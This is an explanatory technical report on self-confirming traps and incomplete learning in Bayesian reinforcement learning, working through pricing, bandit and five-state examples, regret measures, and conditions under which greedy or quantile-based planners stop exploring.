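# Self-confirming traps in Bayesian reinforcement learning

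## What a Bayesian learning agent is and how it can stop learning

A Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent is a program that acts in an environment it does not fully know. It keeps a probability distribution over what that environment might be and revises the distribution after each observation. Its actions earn rewards and may also yield data that improve later choices. In a self-confirming trap, the policy that looks best under the agent's current belief is a poor one in the true environment, but following it produces no data that would change the agent's choice, so the agent keeps following it indefinitely. This can happen even when the agent applies Bayes' rule without error.

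### The environment

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The table of these probabilities is called the transition kernel. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Future rewards are weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

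A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from s onwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that total into the reward now and the value of wherever the agent lands:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

If the agent knew P, it could find the best policy by solving the same equation with a maximum over actions on the right-hand side. But it has to learn P while acting. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026), which named the trap, assumes that the agent knows the rewards and is uncertain only about the transition kernel.

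### The belief, and observations that leave it alone

Bayes' rule is easiest to see with two candidate environments. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who quotes a price to one customer after another and sees only whether each one buys. In one of their examples the probability of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under hypothesis 0 and 0.8 − 0.3p under hypothesis 1. If q is the seller's current probability for hypothesis 1, then after a sale

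new q = q(0.8 − 0.3p) / [q(0.8 − 0.3p) + (1 − q)(1.4 − 0.9p)],

and after a refusal the same formula applies with the two probabilities of refusal. At a price of 0.5 the hypotheses predict a sale with probability 0.95 and 0.65 respectively, so a seller who starts at q = 0.5 moves to about 0.41 after a sale and to 0.875 after a refusal. At a price of 1 both hypotheses predict a sale with probability 0.5. The common factor cancels, and q stays where it was, whether the customer buys or not. A thousand more customers at that price would not help.

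In general, an observation shifts the posterior (the agent's belief after the data) only to the extent that the observation's probability differs across the environments the agent considers possible. An action is informative if the probabilities of its outcomes differ across those environments.

A seller following what Harrison and colleagues call the myopic Bayesian policy always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. The best price is about 0.78 under hypothesis 0 and about 1.33 under hypothesis 1. As q rises from 0 to 1, the myopic price rises from the first price to the second and equals 1 at q = 2/3. A seller with that belief charges 1, learns nothing, keeps the belief and charges 1 again. This price is wrong under both hypotheses. The seller forgoes about 0.044 of expected revenue per customer if hypothesis 0 is true and about 0.033 if hypothesis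 1 is. Harrison and colleagues show that under the myopic policy, prices can also converge to the uninformative price from other starting beliefs.

They also prove that the seller's belief converges under any pricing policy, so convergence is not evidence that the seller has found the truth. If the policy always keeps the two predicted sale probabilities at least some fixed distance apart, the belief converges to the truth exponentially fast.

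There are infinitely many candidates for a whole transition kernel, so most tabular work represents the agent's beliefs with a Dirichlet distribution for each state–action pair, stored as a row of counts with one number for each possible next state. A common prior puts 1 in every cell, and each observed transition adds 1 to its cell. Suppose an action has three possible next states, and ten tries have led to them 7, 2 and 1 times. The row is then 8, 3, 2, and the estimated probability of the first state is 8/13, or about 0.62. The larger the row's total, the narrower the distribution around that estimate. The remaining spread is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data could remove.

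In the version that Song and colleagues use, the rows are independent, so trying one action gives the agent no information about the transitions of another. An agent that repeats one action forever keeps adding to that action's row, but the row of an action it never tries stays at 1, 1, 1, and the choice may depend on that row. An agent with a table of counts can therefore be in a self-confirming trap even while its posterior changes at every step.

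### Regret

The usual measure of the damage is regret, the cumulative shortfall against a policy that is optimal in the true environment. Regret is linear if it grows in proportion to time. For example, the seller stuck at a price of 1 under hypothesis 0 has lost about 44 units of revenue after 1,000 customers and about 440 after 10,000. Regret is sublinear if the average shortfall per step goes to zero. If regret grows like √T, where T is the number of steps, it only slightly more than triples when T increases tenfold. An agent that enters a self-confirming trap and stays there has linear regret, but an agent can have linear regret without being trapped. For example, an agent that takes a random action one step in ten forever will usually have linear regret.

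*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two benchmarks, an oracle that knows the true environment and an oracle that knows only the prior, the distribution the agent starts with. Bayesian regret is the agent's shortfall against the first oracle, averaged over the prior. It is the sum of two parts. The first is the shortfall of the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward under that prior. The second is any further loss from planning worse than the agent could have. A trap can contribute to either part, but the agent planned badly only if the trap contributes to the second.

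Averaging over the prior can also make a trap hard to see. If an agent gets stuck only in environments that together have prior probability 1%, its Bayesian regret still grows linearly, but at a hundredth of the average rate in those environments, so a short experiment could easily miss the trap.

### Three ways to turn a belief into an action

An agent's beliefs alone do not determine which action it takes. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, while a second action gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent considers these two possibilities equally likely, and trying the second action once would reveal which is true.

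**Risk-neutral fixed-belief planning** averages over the posterior and then solves the decision problem as if the averaged environment were the real one. The second action is worth 0.5 per step on average and the safe action 0.6, so the agent takes the safe one. It still updates its belief after every step, but each plan treats the current belief as final, so information has no value in the plan. Since the safe action reveals nothing, the next plan is the same as the last. Certainty equivalence, a similar method from control engineering, uses a single best estimate instead of the average. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) describes it as control on the assumption that estimates will stay as they are. Both methods are greedy algorithms, which always take the action that currently looks best and never explore on purpose.

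**Fixed-belief planning at a low quantile** replaces the average with a pessimistic figure. The α-quantile of an uncertain value is the smallest number z such that the posterior gives probability at least α to values no higher than z. With α = 0.1, the true value lies above z with a probability of roughly 0.9. Song and colleagues apply the quantile at every step of the Bellman equation. In the example, any α up to 0.5 puts the value of the second action at 0, so the cautious agent avoids it even if the safe action yields only 0.01. This caution widens the trap, because a risk-neutral agent would try the second action if the safe one yielded less than 0.5.

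Song and colleagues show that, for a policy the agent follows, the penalty from pessimism shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. An action the agent avoids gets no visits, so its penalty stays. Under a fixed lower-tail rule, α never changes, so only visits can reduce the pessimism.

**Bayes-adaptive planning** makes the belief part of the state. Each possible observation leads to a new state of the world and a new posterior, and the agent plans what it would do after each one. With γ = 0.9, staying safe forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Trying the second action once is worth 10 if it turns out to be the good one and 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 if it does not. The average is 7.7, which is more than 6, so the agent tries it. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the optimal Bayesian policy as one that weighs the information an action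 provides as well as its reward, because information can lead to reward later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness, where the Bayes-optimal driver begins by accelerating and braking a few times, even though this slows the first laps.

Even this agent can stop learning. In the example, trying is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/3. A more impatient agent takes the safe action forever, which is the right choice by its own standard.

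The larger obstacle is computing time. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the number of history-dependent policies grows exponentially with the horizon. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) calls the exact problem computationally intractable and offers a search method that approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of samples increases. In practice, most agents therefore plan with a fixed belief or approximate the adaptive plan, and the quality of the approximation determines whether the plan still accounts for the value of information.

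### Where the idea comes from

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, modeled a seller with unknown demand as a gambler choosing between slot machines, and found that even an optimal seller may never identify the best price. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, extended this result from a finite list of prices to a continuous range. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed for a broad class of control problems that beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. Control theorists found the same failure separately. According to Keskin and Zeevi, Lai and Robbins refuted a conjecture in 1982 that repeated least-squares estimation would always find the right control. The established term for the problem is "incomplete learning", which means that, with positive probability,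 learning stops before the agent knows which action is best. It is unclear who coined the term. Keskin and Zeevi credit Rothschild, while Harrison and colleagues credit McLennan. Harrison and colleagues used "indeterminate equilibrium" in their own 2010 draft, then adopted the common term in the published version, *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. "Self-confirming trap" dates from May 2026, when Song and colleagues used it for an example in which a fixed lower-tail rule never takes the one action that would reveal the environment.

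### Two meanings of "trap"

Much of the reinforcement-learning literature already uses "trap" to mean a state the agent cannot leave, such as the bottom of a cliff. This report calls that an "irreversible state" instead. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, a risky action may lead to an irreversible state where the agent receives a negative reward at every step, whatever it does.

If an agent in a self-confirming trap learned the true transition kernel, it would immediately change its policy and get more reward, because the better action was available all along. An agent in an irreversible state would remain stuck even with that knowledge. Exploration gets an agent out of a self-confirming trap but can also lead it into an irreversible state. That risk is a large part of the reason to plan at a low quantile.

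Psychologists use the word "trap" in a sense closer to the self-confirming trap. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, by Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, defines learning traps as false beliefs that discourage the exploration needed to correct them. A Bayesian agent's belief need not be false in that sense. In the example with the safe action, the agent keeps giving 50% probability to the good environment, which is the true one. But it never distinguishes that environment from a decoy, the environment in which the second action gives no reward and the safe action looks exactly the same.

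The distinction also matters for measurement. Song and colleagues calculate regret by adding up, over the states the agent visits, the difference between the value of the best policy from that state and the value of the agent's own policy. In a state with no exit and the same reward for every action, all policies do equally badly, so the difference is zero and the regret curve goes flat. A self-confirming trap makes the curve climb in a straight line. A flat stretch, however, may mean either that the agent has found the best policy or that it has entered a state it cannot leave, and only the rewards distinguish the two cases.

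## Working through a small environment in which the agent is trapped

### Two arms

The trap needs only one state and two actions, or arms. One arm gives a reward of 0.3 every round, and the agent knows this. The other gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability θ and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1.

Under that prior, θ is at most 0.1 with probability 0.1, so the unknown arm's 0.1-quantile is 0.1. An agent that ranks the arms by this quantile compares 0.1 with 0.3 and takes the known arm. The reward of 0.3 carries no information about θ, so the belief is still uniform in the next round and the agent takes the known arm again. If θ is in fact 0.9, the agent loses 0.6 per round on average, or about 600 over 1,000 rounds.

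The agent never tries the unknown arm, so it never observes an outcome there. A single observed success would raise the arm's 0.1-quantile to √0.1, or about 0.316, which is just above 0.3, and the agent would then try the arm. If that try failed, the quantile would drop to about 0.20 and the agent would go back to the known arm for good.

With θ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent gets stuck about 1% of the time, whereas the cautious agent always does. The risk-neutral agent values the unknown arm at its posterior mean, which starts at 0.5, so it tries the arm at once. After s successes and f failures, the mean is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). Two failures at the start, which have probability 0.01, lower the mean to 1/4, and the agent then abandons the arm forever. Later runs of failures add very little to the probability of getting stuck.

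Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits*, use the same pairing of a fixed arm and an unknown one to make a more general point. If a deterministic rule chooses based only on the posterior, then once it plays the fixed arm it never plays the unknown one again, because playing the fixed arm leaves the posterior unchanged. A rule that randomizes can make a different choice from the same posterior. The affected methods they list include the greedy algorithm and the knowledge gradient, which adds a bonus for what the next observation might reveal. Looking one observation ahead does not guarantee that the agent avoids the trap, because one observation can be too weak to change which arm looks best even when several together would change it.

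When both arms are uncertain, whether the agent gets stuck depends on luck. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of customers who each read all the earlier reviews and then pick the product that looks better to them. It proves that nearly all the customers choose the worse product with a probability that does not vanish as the stream gets longer, so regret grows linearly. Customers who rate a product below its average review fail about as often as customers who use the plain average, however pessimistic they are. The result extends to Bayesian customers with independent beliefs about the two products. In the example above, though, the familiar arm never pays less than the agent expects, so the cautious agent never has a reason to switch.

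### Five states

Song and colleagues' Example 2 is a slightly larger environment in which the informative action leads to reward only if the agent then acts on what it has learned. The agent knows all the rewards but is unsure whether the true transition kernel is P^G (good) or P^B (bad). It gives P^G probability μ. All transitions are deterministic.

| State and action | Reward | Next state under P^G | Next state under P^B |
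|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, safe action a_S | c | s₀ | s₀ |
| s₀, exploratory action a_E | 0 | y_G | y_B |
| y_G or y_B, safe action a_S | c | the same state | the same state |
| y_G or y_B, committing action a_X | 0 | g | b |
| g, any action | 1 | g | g |
| b, any action | 0 | b | b |

The agent starts in s₀. Taking a_E, or "probing", reveals which kernel is true in one step, since it leads to y_G under one kernel and to y_B under the other. The agent can then commit in y_G or play safe in y_B. Taking a_S in s₀ leads back to s₀ under both kernels, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

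Proposition 3 concerns an agent that updates its belief after every transition and then follows the best policy at a fixed quantile level α. If α ≤ 1 − μ and c < γ², the agent takes a_S at every step forever and its belief never changes. If P^G is the true kernel, its regret after T steps is

R_T = T(γ² − c)/(1 − γ).

Suppose γ = 0.9, c = 0.5, α = 0.1 and μ = 0.9. Staying in s₀ forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 under either kernel. Under P^G, an agent that probes and then commits gets nothing for two steps and 1 per step after that, which is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Under P^B, an agent that probes and then plays safe misses one reward of 0.5, so its total is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent never probes, even though it is 90% sure that probing would gain it 3.1 rather than lose it 0.5.

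The proof works backwards from the diagnostic states y_G and y_B. Committing there leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. Since the worse outcome has probability at least α, the 0.1-quantile is 0. Playing safe is worth 5, so both diagnostic states have value 5 in the plan. Probing from s₀ is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while staying is worth 5. Taking one safe step before probing is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.55, and longer delays get closer to 5 without reaching it.

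The value of 5 for y_G is odd because the agent can be in y_G only if P^G is true, and then committing is certain to lead to g. A fixed-belief plan ignores this and values y_G using the agent's current 10% doubt, even though being in y_G would remove that doubt.

The rest of the proof is by induction over time. Suppose that at step t the agent is in s₀ with its original belief. It takes a_S, because 5 is greater than 4.5, and returns to s₀. Both kernels assign probability 1 to that transition, so μ does not change. At step t + 1 the agent is in the same state with the same belief, so it takes a_S again. The two actions are never tied, so the result does not depend on how the program breaks ties.

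The condition α ≤ 1 − μ makes the quantile fall on the bad outcome, and the condition c < γ² makes staying a mistake under P^G. With c = 0.85, for example, staying would be worth 8.5 and probing at most 8.1, so an agent that never probed would be right under both kernels. The cautious agent stays even if c is only 0.01. It then values staying at 0.1 and probing at 0.09, so it passes up a total of 8.1 that it thinks is 90% likely to avoid losing 0.01.

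The numbers above put α exactly at the boundary, since 1 − μ is also 0.1. The trap still occurs, because the probability of the bad outcome only has to reach α. But a literal implementation misses it in double-precision arithmetic, where 1 − 0.9 is 0.09999999999999998. This is less than 0.1, so the quantile becomes 10 instead of 0 and the agent probes. An implementation that estimates the quantile from posterior samples has a similar problem, because nearly half the time fewer than 10% of the draws will be bad. Setting α = 0.09 avoids the rounding error and leaves every value in the example unchanged, although a sampled quantile will also need many draws.

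A correct program should then report values of 5 for s₀, y_G and y_B, 10 for g and 0 for b. In a control run with α = 0.11, the quantile of committing jumps to 10, the values of the diagnostic states rise to 9 and that of s₀ to 8.1, and the agent probes on its first step. The change is abrupt because the belief contains only two kernels.

### What the trap costs

With these numbers R_T is 3.1 per step, or 3,100 after 1,000 steps, but the agent loses only about 0.5 reward per step. Someone who knew that P^G was true would collect 0 on each of the first two steps and 1 on every step after that, for a total of T − 2. The trapped agent collects 0.5T, which is 0.5T − 2 less. That is a loss of 48 after 100 steps and 498 after 1,000.

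The two figures differ because Song and colleagues add up gaps in value rather than gaps in reward. Each value gap includes all discounted future losses, so the sum counts the same lost reward many times. A permanent loss of 0.5 per step has a discounted value of 5. Getting to g takes two steps that earn 0 instead of 1, which loses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Subtracting this from 5 leaves 3.1. Both measures grow linearly, so either can be used to detect the trap, but their slopes are not comparable.

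The measure also counts losses from plans that the agent never carries out. In the control run with α = 0.11, when P^B is the true kernel, the agent's first policy is to probe and then commit. This policy is worth 0 under P^B, so the first step adds 5 to the regret. The agent actually loses only 0.5, because after landing in y_B it updates its belief, makes a new plan and plays safe. A comparison of a cautious agent with a bolder one should therefore include the rewards as well as this measure.

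If P^B is true, the agent that never probes has no regret, since staying is the best policy. Its log is the same under P^B and P^G, a long run of safe actions that each give a reward of 0.5 and lead back to s₀. P^B is thus a decoy for P^G, and the agent cannot distinguish them however much of this data it collects. With μ = 0.9, the agent's belief does imply that its policy is probably suboptimal, and its expected regret is 0.9 × 3.1 = 2.79 per step. But a rule based only on the 0.1-quantile does not use this expectation.

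### Four planners in the same environment

Song and colleagues attribute the trap to the fixed lower-tail rule. That is right for μ = 0.9, but their planner could also keep an agent from exploring either because it is cautious or because it plans as if its belief will never change. The table below varies these two features separately at three levels of μ, with γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5 as before. Song and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the values come from solving their example by hand for each planner. Each entry is the value the planner assigns to probing, and staying is always worth 5.

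| Planner | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.4 | μ = 0.1 | Probes only if μ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, fixed-belief | 7.29, probes | 4.5, stays | 4.5, stays | 0.617 |
| Risk-neutral, Bayes-adaptive | 7.74, probes | 5.94, probes | 4.86, stays | 0.139 |
| 0.1-quantile, fixed-belief | 4.5, stays | 4.5, stays | 4.5, stays | 0.9 |
| 0.1-quantile, Bayes-adaptive | 4.5, stays | 4.5, stays | 4.5, stays | 0.9 |

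The risk-neutral fixed-belief planner averages the two kernels. It has to choose a single action for all the diagnostic states, since it plans as if its belief will not change when it reaches them. Probing is worth 8.1μ if it then commits and 4.5 if it plays safe. The planner probes if the larger of these values exceeds 5, which requires μ above 5/8.1, or about 0.617.

The risk-neutral Bayes-adaptive planner can commit under P^G and play safe under P^B, so it values probing at 8.1μ + 4.5(1 − μ), which exceeds 5 when μ is above about 0.139. At μ = 0.9, the ability to adapt adds 0.45 to the value of probing, and both risk-neutral planners probe. At μ = 0.4, it adds 1.44, which is enough to make the Bayes-adaptive planner probe when the other does not.

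The cautious Bayes-adaptive planner also accounts for its ability to adapt. It calculates that probing yields 8.1 with probability μ and 4.5 with probability 1 − μ, then takes the 0.1-quantile, which is 4.5 as long as the bad kernel has a probability of at least 0.1. The planner correctly calculates that a failed probe would lose only 0.5, but it gives no weight to the gain from a successful one.

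This result doesn't depend much on using a quantile as the risk measure. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, and shows that a Bayes-adaptive policy that optimizes CVaR remains averse to uncertainty about which environment is the true one. In the example at μ = 0.9, the worst tenth of the outcomes all come from the bad kernel, so a planner that uses CVaR at the 10% level also values probing at 4.5 and stays. It starts to probe when μ is above about 0.914, a slightly higher threshold than the quantile planner's.

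### Three separate causes

Suppose P^G is the true kernel, so every "stays" in the table is a self-confirming trap. At μ = 0.9, caution causes the trap. Both risk-neutral planners escape, while the cautious planner stays even when it is Bayes-adaptive. Caution also protects the agent from very little here, because the agent can recover from a failed probe with a loss of 0.5. In Song and colleagues' example with an irreversible state, the same caution protects the agent from a large loss.

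At μ = 0.4, a second cause of the trap is **ignoring the value of information**. The risk-neutral fixed-belief planner stays even though it has no aversion to uncertainty, so removing a cautious fixed-belief agent's caution would not be enough to free it. For instance, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 frees the agent at μ = 0.9 but not at μ = 0.4, where the bad kernel has probability 0.6.

Bayes-adaptive planning never helps a cautious agent in the table, but it can if the diagnostic states have one more action, a_Z, which leads to b under P^G and to g under P^B. The agent can then reach g under either kernel, and a probe reveals which action to use, so probing is worth 8.1 whichever kernel is true. A cautious Bayes-adaptive planner therefore values probing at 8.1 and probes. A cautious fixed-belief planner evaluates a_X and a_Z separately and gives each a quantile of 0, because each has a probability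 of at least 0.1 of leading to b. It values probing at 4.5 and stays in s₀ forever, although probing could not have hurt it. At μ = 0.5 the risk-neutral fixed-belief planner makes the same mistake, because it treats each action as an even bet worth 4.5. As with the seller who charges a price of 1, the agent's choice is wrong in every environment it considers possible.

At μ = 0.1 even the risk-neutral Bayes-adaptive planner stays because of its prior. Given that prior, probing has a lower expected return than staying, even with the value of information counted in full. A more patient agent would probe at a lower probability of success. If P^G is true, the agent still loses 3.1 per step in Song and colleagues' measure, but better planning could not have prevented that. The same loss at μ = 0.4 is avoidable, because a better planner with the same belief would have probed.

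The prior can also determine whether a fixed-belief planner gets trapped. In a more realistic example, *Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates an online florist who bids for search advertising without knowing how strongly clicks respond to the bid. Some visitors arrive even without a bid, but only a positive bid yields data about paid clicks. One simulated seller plans each season with the posterior-mean click curve, so it is risk-neutral and its belief stays fixed while it plans. The seller pays its bid on every click, including those it would have received for free, so bidding is worthwhile only if it brings in enough extra visitors.

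Mohammadi gives this seller a prior with 98% of its weight on a click curve that barely responds to any bid the seller is allowed to make. The average curve is nearly flat, so the best bid given that curve is zero, and bidding zero doesn't change the seller's belief about the click curve. The seller therefore never bids, and every season it forgoes more than half the revenue a fully informed seller would earn. Mohammadi proves that the seller's regret grows linearly whenever advertising would in fact have been profitable and the planned bid is zero at every belief the seller can reach without bidding.

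With a uniform prior, the same kind of seller bids from the start, and the clicks it receives keep correcting its belief. In a strong market, its total regret over 500 seasons is $11.40, while a fully informed seller earns about $804 in a single season. Regret here is lost revenue, without the repeated counting in Song and colleagues' measure. The seller with the pessimistic prior uses the same planning method and is no more averse to uncertainty, since neither seller has any such aversion. The trap requires both a pessimistic prior and fixed-belief planning.

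### The same trap with a table of counts

Example 2 uses a belief with only two kernels, which is convenient for a proof but unusual in practice. Under this belief, a probe also reveals where the committing action leads. The usual table of counts cannot represent such a belief because its rows are independent, so an agent that uses the table and arrives in y_G still knows nothing about the committing action and has to try it to find out where it leads. A program therefore needs the two-kernel belief to reproduce Proposition 3.

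A different small environment shows what the trap looks like with counts. From s₀, each of two actions leads either to a state that pays 1 or to a state that pays 0, and the agent then returns to s₀. It knows the rewards but not the probabilities. Each action has a row with two counts that both start at 1, which amounts to a uniform prior on its chance of success. The familiar action succeeds 30% of the time, and the agent has never tried the other one. The table shows how a 0.1-quantile planner rates the familiar action as data come in. (These figures are again worked out from the definitions.)

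| Record of the familiar action | Posterior mean | 0.1-quantile | Penalty for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 tries | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 30 successes in 100 tries | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 300 successes in 1,000 tries | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The untried action keeps a mean of 0.5, a quantile of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.4 throughout. Unlike in Example 2, the agent's belief about the familiar action changes, but in a way that makes escape less likely. Each visit makes the familiar action look safer, so the gap between the two actions' quantiles grows from 0.07 to 0.18, even though the familiar action has not become any better.

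The growing gap makes an accidental escape less likely over time. After 3 successes in 10 tries, eight failures in a row would push the familiar action's quantile below 0.10, and the agent would switch. After 30 successes in 100 tries, it would take about 140. If the agent's first try of the familiar action had failed, the quantile would have dropped to 0.05 and the agent would have switched immediately. Whether the agent gets trapped in an environment like this therefore depends heavily on early luck, and the trap can easily fail to appear in a single run.

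Song and colleagues prove a general bound on the penalty. For a state–action pair with N visits in an environment with S states, the gap between the posterior mean of the next state's value and its α-quantile is at most

[1/(1 − γ)] × √[2 ln(1/α)/(N + S)].

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and five states, the bound is 9.6 for a state-action pair the agent has never visited, and the highest possible value is 10. The bound falls to 2.1 after 100 visits and to 0.21 after 10,000. For an untried action, it is still 9.6 after the agent has spent a million steps elsewhere.

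Mohammadi's florist is in a similar position. Its belief about the click curve is independent of its belief about what customers are willing to pay, and visitors who arrive without a bid keep supplying data about the latter. The florist's model of its customers therefore keeps improving while its belief about the click curve stays fixed. Detecting this trap requires checking whether the part of the posterior that the choice depends on is still changing, because the posterior as a whole continues to change.

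Song and colleagues' results with Dirichlet beliefs are consistent with this account. The simulations use RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent starts at one end of a chain of states, near a small reward, and must reach the other end for a large one. On a chain of six states, a planner with α fixed at 0.1 stayed near the start and earned little more than the small reward of 0.005 per step. On a chain of ten states, planners with α fixed at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly linearly. An α of 0.5 is close to risk-neutral once an action has a reasonable amount of data, so caution alone is unlikely to explain the result on the longer chain.

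## Checking whether a set of possible environments allows a trap

### Four conditions

The environments described so far contain a trap by design. Someone building an agent usually starts with a decision rule and a set of environments the agent might face, and needs to know whether the two together allow a trap. A few test runs may miss it, but four conditions are enough to establish it. They generalize the argument that Song and colleagues give for their five-state environment:

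1. The rule is a fixed function of the belief. In the same state with the same belief, the agent always does the same thing.
2. The action that the rule picks has the same distribution of outcomes under every environment still in play, meaning every environment to which the belief gives positive probability.
3. The agent stays in states where this holds.
4. Some environment still in play has a better policy.

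When conditions 1 to 3 hold, the agent's belief stops changing, as it does at the seller's price of 1, and the rule keeps making the same choice. Condition 4 means that repeating this choice could be a mistake. If condition 4 fails, the agent loses nothing by repeating it, as in the five-state environment with a safe reward of 0.85.

Condition 3 matters when the policy passes through several states. Suppose the safe action in s₀ led to the diagnostic state 1% of the time. The agent would still never choose to probe, but it would find out which kernel is true after about 100 steps on average. A check therefore has to cover every state the policy can reach, including those it rarely reaches.

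An agent with a table of counts rarely meets condition 2, because its belief keeps changing even in a trap. For such an agent, the requirement of identical outcomes can be replaced with the requirement that every belief its own data lead to produces the same choice in the states it visits. The rule must still be fixed, and a better policy must still exist. This version is harder to check because it concerns a whole sequence of beliefs. It also usually holds only with some probability, since the data are random and a long enough run of failures with the familiar action would get the agent out of the trap.

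### Decoys and self-identifiability

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) determines exactly when a greedy algorithm can fail in this way, for any finite set of candidate environments. It begins with bandits, which have one state and K arms. The algorithm starts with a finite list of reward functions, each giving every arm a mean reward, and the true function, f\*, is on the list. Each observed reward is the true mean plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Once it has some warm-up data, the algorithm repeatedly finds the function with the least squared error on all the rewards so far and takes the arm with the highest mean reward under that function.

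A suboptimal arm is self-identifiable if its true mean reward is enough to show that it is suboptimal. In other words, every function on the list that agrees with f\* about this arm ranks some other arm higher. The whole problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal arms are. A decoy is a function f_dec on the list whose best arm a_dec satisfies

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*),

where a\* is the truly best arm. The two notions are opposites. If a suboptimal arm is not self-identifiable, some function agrees with the truth about that arm and ranks it best, and that function is a decoy. Conversely, a decoy's best arm cannot be self-identifiable.

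If the mean rewards of two arms must add up to 1, an agent that keeps pulling an arm with a mean of 0.4 will learn that the other arm has a mean of 0.6, so there is no decoy. If the means are unrelated, the same data are compatible with a mean of 0.3 for the other arm, and that possibility is a decoy.

Theorem 3 of Slivkins and colleagues has two halves. Let Γ be the smallest nonzero difference, on any arm, between f\* and another function on the list, and let T₀ be the number of warm-up rounds. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy algorithm's expected regret after t rounds is at most

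T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t),

whatever the warm-up data. For the proof, suppose the algorithm has pulled a suboptimal arm N times. Once N is large enough, the arm's average reward is very likely within Γ/2 of its true mean, and no other value on the list is that close. The best-fitting function could still be wrong about this arm if it fitted the others well enough to compensate. To rule that out, the proof compares total squared errors, measured from each arm's average reward. The error of f\* is only about K, up to logarithmic factors, however long the run. A function that is wrong about the arm has an error of at least N(Γ/2)², which is larger once N exceeds roughly K/Γ². From then on the best-fitting function agrees with f\* about the arm, and self-identifiability implies that it ranks another arm higher, so the algorithm stops pulling this one.

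The other half concerns problems with a decoy. If the warm-up consists of one sample per arm, then with some probability p_dec > 0 the greedy algorithm pulls the decoy arm in every later round, forever. The proof describes one way for this to happen. Let Γ_dec be the same gap as Γ, measured from the decoy instead of from f\*. On every other arm, the single warm-up reward happens to land within Γ_dec/2 of the value the decoy gives it. On the decoy arm, the running average stays within Γ_dec/2 of the true mean at all times. The decoy then fits every arm better than any other function does, so the algorithm pulls the decoy arm. That adds data only where the decoy is correct, and the misleading samples from the other arms stay as they are. The two events involve different arms, so they are independent, and each has positive probability. Expected regret is therefore at least

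(t − T₀) · p_dec · [f\*(a\*) − f\*(a_dec)],

which grows linearly.

The probability may be tiny. The proof shows only that p_dec is at least e^(−O(K/Γ_dec²)), and with five arms and a gap of 0.1 this bound is e^(−500c) for an unspecified constant c. The actual probability can be much higher. Suppose two unrelated arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and otherwise 0. There is a 5% chance that the single warm-up pull of the better arm gives 0 and that of the worse arm gives 1, after which the algorithm never returns to the better arm.

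How much a small probability of getting stuck matters depends on how long the agent runs. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) splits regret into a linear part, which comes from settling on a wrong arm, and a transient part, which comes from learning and does not depend on the horizon. If the agent gets stuck with probability one in a million and then loses 0.5 per round, the expected linear part is only 0.5 after a million rounds.

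Slivkins and colleagues also show that when the greedy algorithm succeeds, its success has little to do with the algorithm itself. They call an algorithm information-aware if it never takes an arm once the data have determined the arm's mean reward and that mean shows the arm is suboptimal. In a self-identifiable problem, every information-aware algorithm has sublinear regret, whether or not it explores.

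### Environments with states

The same characterization extends to almost any kind of feedback. In Theorem 10, Slivkins and colleagues replace arms with policies and reward functions with models, where a model gives the joint distribution of the reward and everything else the agent observes under each policy. This covers episodic reinforcement learning, in which the environment restarts after each episode and the agent observes the full sequence of states and actions. The greedy algorithm now picks the model with the highest likelihood and follows its best policy for the next episode. A decoy must match the true model's entire distribution of rewards and observations under the decoy's best policy, so there are fewer decoys when the agent observes more. The algorithm again has sublinear regret for any warm-up data if there is no decoy, and linear regret for some warm-up data if there is one.

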